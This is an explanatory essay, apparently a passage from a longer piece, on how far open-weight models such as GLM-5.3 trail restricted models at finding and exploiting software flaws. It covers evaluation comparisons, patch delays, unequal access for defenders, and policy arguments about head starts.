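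*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If both models had 410 independent attempts, the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the test does not show that either model is better. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of a free rival, but other evaluators have reached broadly similar conclusions about how far open-weight models are behind.

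In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 is about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count those months back from late October to late March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. By that count, Epoch's estimate agrees with Anthropic's, and the gap looks longer only because Epoch counted to a later date.

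Tests of the previous model, GLM-5.2, gave similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's centre for testing AI, found it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the same four-month gap on short tasks but a gap of nearly seven months on simulated network attacks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, so they now have less time than before.

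How much a head start achieves depends on how fast software makers can deliver repairs. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a head start of H months, and each repair takes d months to reach users. When the head start ends, the share of those flaws that users are protected against is

$$1-\frac{d}{H}$$

Repairs that take one month leave 80% of a five-month head start, while repairs that take three months leave 40%. Shortening the head start to four months would reduce that 40% to 25%. Organisations that are slow to install updates therefore lose the most when open-weight models catch up faster.

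Patches can also help attackers, because developers of open-source software often publish the patched code some time before they send users an update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, an Epoch AI study, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such patches for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A software company that finds a flaw with a restricted model can therefore reveal it to users of an open model by publishing the patch. Developers could publish the patch and send the update at almost the same time, but outside programmers would then have less opportunity to check the patch.

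### Defenders without access

Restricted access helped the organisations that had it, but most companies, hospitals and small software projects were not members of Glasswing. They benefited when a member repaired software they used, but they could not run Mythos Preview on their own systems, where a wrong setting can be as dangerous as a flaw in the code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), writing about the Hugging Face incident, argues that unequal access to strong models is making software harder to secure.

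The release of GLM-5.3 gave both these defenders and criminals a strong model. Fasano and colleagues accept that it can help people secure their systems, but they think its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. Open-weight models are also cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The savings can help a small company test its own network or help a criminal attack more targets.

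The evidence since GLM-5.3's release does not show whether attackers or defenders have gained more. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. But attackers rarely announce which model they used, and a month is a short time to discover a careful intrusion.

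By the end of the month Lambert was less confident. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious flaw disclosures, which people had begun to call "Black October", as the moment when the risks started to materialise. Incident response teams were under strain, but Lambert also thought this looked like "the system working", because more people were finding and repairing flaws. Disclosures would be expected to rise if defenders were using the new models well, but attackers could be using them at the same time. Counts of successful attacks on patched and unpatched systems would be better evidence.

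A commentary published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that dangerous models can't be kept from criminals, and that governments should concentrate on securing their own and private systems. GLM-5.3 caught up quickly, which supports the first claim. But a delay is still useful, because securing systems takes time, and Glasswing's members used their head start to find thousands of flaws. A government that followed the commentary's advice would still want the next head start to be as long as possible and to include more of the people who have to install the repairs.
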